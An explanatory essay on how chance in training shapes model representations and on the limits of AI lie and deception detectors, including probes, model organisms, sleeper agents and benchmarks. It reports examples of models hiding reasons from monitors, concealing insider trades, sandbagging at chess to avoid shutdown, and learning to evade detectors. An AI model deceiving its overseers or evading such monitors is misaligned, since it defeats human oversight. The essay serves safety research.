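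Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalize. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalized best. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from the point where each first reached the same loss, scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The pretraining seed mattered more than chance in fine-tuning, explaining 74% of the variation in a random sample of 43 models, each fine-tuned ten times.

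Yang and Park found no simple way to pick a lucky seed either. They combined the starting weights of each of ten runs with the data orders of the other nine and pretrained all 90 new combinations. A run's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights.

The experiment also counts against judging a world model by how well a probe can read it. Yang and Park measured how accurately they could decode the cities' coordinates from each pretrained model. That accuracy and other summaries of the map's shape barely correlated with later generalization, with no correlation stronger than 0.16. A probe for the answer to the new task predicted generalization better, but only seven of the 27 models with the highest scores on that probe were in the top 15 for generalization.

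### Copying a representation and copying behavior

Yang and Park changed the internal map directly to test whether it caused these differences, since the correlations alone don't establish that. In a separate version of the setup, they added each city's true coordinates to the model's activity throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.90, so an accurate map was enough for good generalization. When they shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a consistent but wrong location, the score stayed at 0.17.

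They then tried to move a good model's map into a poor one. They continued pretraining the poor model (the recipient) on ordinary text while penalizing differences between its activity at the fifth of six layers and that of the good model (the teacher):

*L* = ‖*h*_recipient − *h*_teacher‖²

Here *h* is the activity at that layer. They kept the penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which copies its behavior on that text instead. The table gives scores on the test questions. The last recipient had never seen a statement relating cities in the two groups.

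| Recipient | Ordinary fine-tuning | After copying behavior | After copying the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor model A | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
| Poor model B | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Model pretrained with the groups apart | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

Copying the teacher's behavior raised the two poor models' agreement with it on the most likely next token from 81% to 83% or 84%, but didn't improve their generalization. The teacher and the recipients had similar outputs but different internals, like the two networks that drew the same skull, and here the internal difference determined what a model could learn next.

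The copied map didn't last on its own. When Yang and Park dropped the penalty before fine-tuning, one recipient's score reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other's was 0.10. They also copied behavior only on familiar text, so the result doesn't show that two models could answer every possible input identically and still differ in some hidden ability.

Both sides of the dispute over origins can use this experiment. The teacher's map helped recipients that hadn't developed it themselves, which supports the view that structure matters regardless of its history. But the spread among the 278 models shows that neither the loss nor good performance on familiar questions determines which map a model will have. Each map presumably helped its model in training, so it is selected structure, but which of many adequate maps the model got was a matter of chance, like the split between the two weights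 in the earlier example.

Early training data also had lasting effects. None of 30 runs pretrained with the groups kept separate generalized across them. Adding statements after pretraining that related the groups didn't help in any of 25 runs. An auditor who knew the two kinds of data had arrived separately would have had good reason to expect this failure.

### A test for auditors, and how far the result carries

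Yang and Park's experiments suggest a test that doesn't require examples of the new situation. In ordinary fine-tuning, models with poor maps still learned the training questions by reshaping their representations. When Yang and Park penalized such changes, these models struggled even with familiar kinds of questions. Scores on those questions then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and their correlation with generalization rose from 0.51 to 0.67. An auditor could therefore fine-tune a model while penalizing changes to its representations, and treat a failure to learn as a warning.

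They repeated the copying experiment in real language models, using Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten public versions that differ only in their seed. They taught the models which cities invented people lived in and which countries those cities were in. They then tested whether the models could name the country where a person lived when they had seen only the person's city and the city's country as separate facts.

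After ordinary fine-tuning, scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds of the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 across seeds of the larger one. Copying a strong seed's representation into the weakest small model raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40. Part of that gain came from limiting how much the model changed, since holding it to its own original representation gave 0.26. In the larger model, copying from deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from early layers added little or nothing, and copying behavior instead of representations left scores close to those from ordinary fine-tuning.

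The Pythia results make it less likely that the effect is limited to artificial maps, but both models are tiny by current standards and the new task was also artificial. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on a frontier model, where far more varied data might make the outcome depend less on chance. Yang and Park also couldn't identify which property of a map makes it useful. Copying raised poor models only to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 possible with true coordinates, though the two figures come from different setups.

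Chance in training most directly weakens the claim that a model's knowledge of the world will carry over to new tasks. A low loss and a readable internal map don't establish this, and neither does good performance by an earlier model trained the same way. A developer who retrains a system with a new random seed would have to test again whether its abilities, and any safety behavior that depends on them, extend to the new task.

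## Which claims about detecting deception are weakened

An auditor who can't establish a system's goals or knowledge may still hope to detect its lies. Researchers have built detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and some catch most of the lies in their makers' tests. These results don't establish that a detector responds to an intention to deceive, or that it will keep working on new kinds of lies and later models. Incidental structure weakens those two claims much more than it weakens the test results.

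### From labeled examples to an alarm

Researchers who build a deception probe start with two sets of examples, one in which the model is deceptive and one in which it is honest. They record the model's activity *h*, a long list of numbers, in each example. The simplest way to get a direction from these recordings is to subtract one average from the other:

*v* = mean(*h* | deceptive) − mean(*h* | honest)

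A new reply gets the score *v* · *h*, and the probe raises an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published the best-known version in 2025. They trained their probe on simple factual statements preceded by instructions to be honest or deceptive. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens, and set the threshold so that the probe would flag only 1% of ordinary replies. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

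The direction *v* includes everything that differed on average between the two sets, related to deception or not. Suppose a model's activity is a pair of numbers (*lying*, *character*). The *lying* number is 1 if the model is lying and 0 otherwise, and the *character* number is 3 if the model is playing a character and 0 otherwise. In the training examples, the model plays a character whenever it lies and never when it is honest. The averages for the lying and honest examples are (1, 3) and (0, 0), so *v* is (1, 3).

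| Reply | Activity | Score | Alarm at a threshold of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, in character (training) | (1, 3) | 10 | Yes |
| Honest, out of character (training) | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Honest, in character (new) | (0, 3) | 9 | Yes |
| Lie, out of character (new) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

The probe is perfect on its training examples and wrong on both new kinds of reply.

Training may well have selected the character signal because it helps a language model predict dialogue, so the signal needn't be incidental structure. Only its link with lying is accidental, a result of the researchers' choice of examples.

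A true by-product of lying could be much more useful. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a feature active during deception might help cause it or might be a by-product, like stress in human liars. Interrogators can use stress even though people can lie without it. A probe's value therefore depends on whether its signal still accompanies lies outside the training examples, and nobody can test that without trustworthy examples of lies.

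### Examples that may not be deception

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have such examples. They are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A stick insect gives predators false beliefs without trying to, so its deception isn't strategic. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play, is harder to classify. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly skeptical.

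Language models raise the same difficulty. In one earlier experiment, a model summarized loan applications and earned reward for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants more critically. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it may have learned the habit without any plan.

Models are reluctant to lie, so many test sets give them a role to play. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a Secret Service agent whom the President asks about a possible security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied that all the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. In another popular test,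 the model plays a trading bot that can trade on inside information and then has to report to its boss. If the model hides the trade, it may be deceiving the boss or telling a story about a bot that does.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini kept this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only when given convincing evidence or prompts that resembled jailbreaks. But when they told it to pretend to be Qwen, it dropped the identity when asked to stop roleplaying. They think the first instruction changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen a mistake rather than a lie.

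A probe trained on examples like these could score well by detecting fiction or unusual instructions rather than deception. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer, since models sometimes write that they intend to deceive. But every deceptive example would then contain a written plan, so a probe could score well by detecting that wording and still miss a model that deceived without it.

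*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) raises a problem that better labels wouldn't solve. To call a system deceptive is to describe it in terms of beliefs and aims, whereas interpretability researchers describe mechanisms, and nobody knows in general how the two descriptions correspond. Sometimes the correspondence is simple, as in models that have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal. Researchers can then replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction.

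Deception may have no counterpart of this kind. It might depend on several simpler abilities, such as predicting what a listener will believe, or on the organization of the whole system. Angelou and Smith borrow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is.

A probe can succeed even if deception has no single counterpart in the network, because it only has to separate two sets of examples. In that case, the direction it finds must be something that correlates with deception. The probe may work on every case its makers test, but they can't conclude from this that it measures the model's intent.

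### Lies as a narrower target

Some researchers remain optimistic because they are trying to detect something easier than deliberate deception. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. The model needn't intend to mislead anyone, or even be aware of the falsehood while it answers. They chose this definition because it covers the false statements that a developer could in principle detect with access only to the model. Detecting these statements matters most when the model knows more than the people checking it. If the detector also flags fiction, developers can ignore those results.

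Researchers can often check what a model believes by looking at its other behavior. One of Wang and colleagues' models followed instructions written in a simple cipher but denied knowing about them. It also followed new instructions in the same cipher, so it evidently understood them. In another test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered multiple-choice questions correctly when they were neutral but incorrectly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose.

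Smith and colleagues reply that this target has similar problems, because a prompt may change a model's belief and a model may produce a false sentence by reflex. In a 2026 retrospective on a lie-detection competition, the research group EleutherAI objects that the definition is also too broad. In its example, a model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces that it will now give a deceptive answer, and then says that Ankara is in Luxembourg. The definition counts this as a lie, although the model has just told the reader the truth. Wang and colleagues accept that meanings and beliefs can be ambiguous, but think their own tests mostly avoid such cases.

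The narrower definition makes labels easier to check. But even a perfect detector of lies under that definition would not show that the model meant to mislead anyone, and it would miss a model that deceived by leaving things out.

Wang and colleagues measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5. When they showed a model a transcript of its own conversation and asked whether it contained false statements, the average AUROC over their tests was 0.82. Training the model to be honest beforehand raised the average to 0.88. Probes did worse than these simple methods. The Apollo method had scored 0.964 on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but the closest matching setup scored only 0.696 on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Training and testing on just the last token raised the score to 0.816.

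### Results on unfamiliar lies

In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of tests that varies both what a model lies about and why it lies. Some of the models lie because of a prompt, and others because of their training. According to Cooney and colleagues, two kinds of detector scored near chance in many of the settings. One was the Apollo probe, and the other uses the pattern of a model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after a suspected lie.

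One possible explanation is that developers had trained detectors on lies written for the model, which might differ from lies it produces itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Anthropic in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collecting about 200,000 labeled examples of models' own replies in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model learned that it would be shut down if it played too well. In another, a user stated a wrong opinion and the model could agree or disagree.

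Hopkins and colleagues then trained Google's Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied, using half of the lie types for training and the rest for testing. On familiar types, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On unfamiliar types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the training. Adding more kinds of lies to the training data didn't help. Detectors did transfer between settings that looked alike, such as from denying an ability to playing chess badly on purpose. These detectors are whole fine-tuned models, so the results don't directly measure probes.

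The pattern suggests that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting, such as agreeing with a user. But labeling errors may also have contributed. About 25% of the labels changed when Hopkins and colleagues had another model review them, and some of the remaining "lies" may have been reflexes or changes of belief. A model might also be unable to tell why it gave an answer, in which case training could not teach it to report the reason.

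EleutherAI found the same kind of failure in probes. After entering Aletheia's Quest, a July 2026 competition to detect lies by models with 27 billion to 120 billion parameters, it ran five linear probes on a wider collection of datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but was significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset, scoring lies below honest replies. The two-number probe would also be inverted on a dataset where only the honest replies were in character. EleutherAI interprets its results to mean that the probes find real signals of lying in particular settings, but that the meaning of those signals changes with the context.

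Its best detector without access to the models' internals averaged an AUROC of 0.926, and adding internal signals raised this only to 0.945. Most of this performance came from a small separate model that judged the conversations, and this judge relied on a different kind of accidental link. EleutherAI demonstrated this with 120 trivia questions. Gemma 3 reliably knew the answers to half of them and reliably didn't know the rest. The reply to every question was the same polite "I don't know", so the replies contained no clue, yet three judge models identified the false denials with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself predicted false denials even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

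The judges apparently used their own knowledge as a stand-in for Gemma's. That works when the two models have similar knowledge, but it helps little with a system that has much more knowledge than its judge. An auditor who reads conversations instead of activations can therefore still be relying on signals that merely accompany lies.

### What model organisms test

Researchers have often tested detectors on model organisms because no one has a confirmed example of a highly capable model that acquired a hidden aim and lies to protect it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues described "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave only when a trigger phrase appeared. MacDiarmid and colleagues soon reported that simple probes could detect them. Smith and colleagues doubt that this result is much evidence about strategic deception, since a sleeper agent may only be carrying out a conditioned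 reflex, and probes that detect this might miss planned deception.

Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say. Many are based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at reporting on itself. According to a shorter account of *Did you lie?*, the ordinary version of that model falsely confessed to things like hidden goals on 17% to 27% of the questions in three datasets.

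They therefore trained 13 new organisms whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. For example, one believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The gender models also acted on their belief in new tasks, in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with a newer one, although not every task required them to.

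They compared detection of these trained lies with that of lies ordinary models told because of a prompt. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5 again. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
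| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked lies the model was trained to tell above honest replies 75% of the time, but its threshold was wrong, so its alarms were little better than chance. A network can therefore still contain a signal of deception when the detector built on that signal is no longer useful.

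The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly when Cooney and colleagues produced the gender models' behavior with prompts instead of fine-tuning, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the trained lies. A separate model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the test was easier for it because the researchers had kept only examples whose reasoning revealed the belief.

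Model organisms can also make detection look too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, such as one trained on false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning and compared its activity on the first five tokens. For the cake-baking model, the average difference pointed to words like "culinary", and adding it to the model's activity made the model write recipes in response to unrelated requests.

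An AI agent that had this information and could ask the model five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. The best agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad training, such as the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, left little or no such trace. An auditing method that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on model organisms but miss a flaw that arose in ordinary training.

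When Minder and colleagues removed the traces, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, so fine-tuning had selected the traces. That means they aren't incidental in the strict sense, but they are incidental to the flaw the model organism is supposed to represent, because they come from training on data about a single subject. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text was enough to make the agents fail, though it also made some models learn the false facts less well.

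These traces matter less for a probe that compares replies from a single model. If fine-tuning adds the same shift *δ* to the activity on every input, the score becomes

*v* · (*h* + *δ*) = *v* · *h* + *v* · *δ*

A constant trace adds the same amount to every reply's detector score, so it doesn't change how lies rank against honest replies. The shift would help distinguish a flawed model from a clean one, but it would also make a threshold set on the clean model unreliable. A trace that varied with the topic could change the ranking too. But Cooney and colleagues' detectors did worse on lies that models were trained to tell than on lies they were prompted to tell, so any traces in their model organisms didn't make the lies easy to catch.

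Researchers can avoid this problem by studying models that were not built as test cases. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) use open models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. Qwen3 models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information even when their answers are false.

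### Traces that nothing has shaped to mislead

A detector can also be more reliable because the structure it reads is incidental. Training acts directly on what a model says, so if it rewards a model for denying a hidden goal, the denials will become more convincing and an auditor should trust them less. If a trace in the model's activity has no effect on the loss, gradient descent does nothing to disguise it. Such a trace can therefore be better evidence than the model's own account of itself.

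The same lack of pressure means that nothing preserves the trace, so it may fade or change as training continues. It also doesn't make a signal informative. The probes that EleutherAI tested had presumably faced no pressure to mislead, but they still inverted. An auditor first has to show that a trace accompanies deception across many kinds of cases. The trace's incidental origin then gives a reason to think the model hasn't learned to fake it.

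That reason no longer applies once someone uses the detector in training. Training a model against a lie detector can make the model more honest, but it can also teach the model to evade the detector. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their model organisms against detectors, so even their better results don't show that a detector would keep working after such training.

### Detectors in use

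Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong hope for lie detection. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one tool among many, even if it responds only to something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that a detector could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability". They think the weak hope is plausible but that current methods are far from achieving the strong one. Detection may improve as models become more capable, since all four of their detectors did better on prompted lies as capability increased across 31 models.

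A weak detector's usefulness depends on how common lies are. Suppose 100 replies in 100,000 are lies, and a probe catches 73% of them while flagging 1% of honest replies. It will catch 73 lies and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms will be real. Reviewers might accept that ratio if a second check takes little effort, but the alarms alone wouldn't justify withdrawing a model. Wang and colleagues' prompted detectors mostly flagged around 5% of Claude's replies to ordinary questions. Some of those replies contained errors, and the researchers think most of the detectors would plausibly help people search through many past conversations.

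In "Interpretability team priorities update", the December 2026 post quoted earlier, Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense. They work differently from the probes described here, but an alarm from either kind of detector points reviewers to a conversation that they can check by other means. The absence of an alarm is reassuring only about the kinds of lies that someone has tested the detector on.
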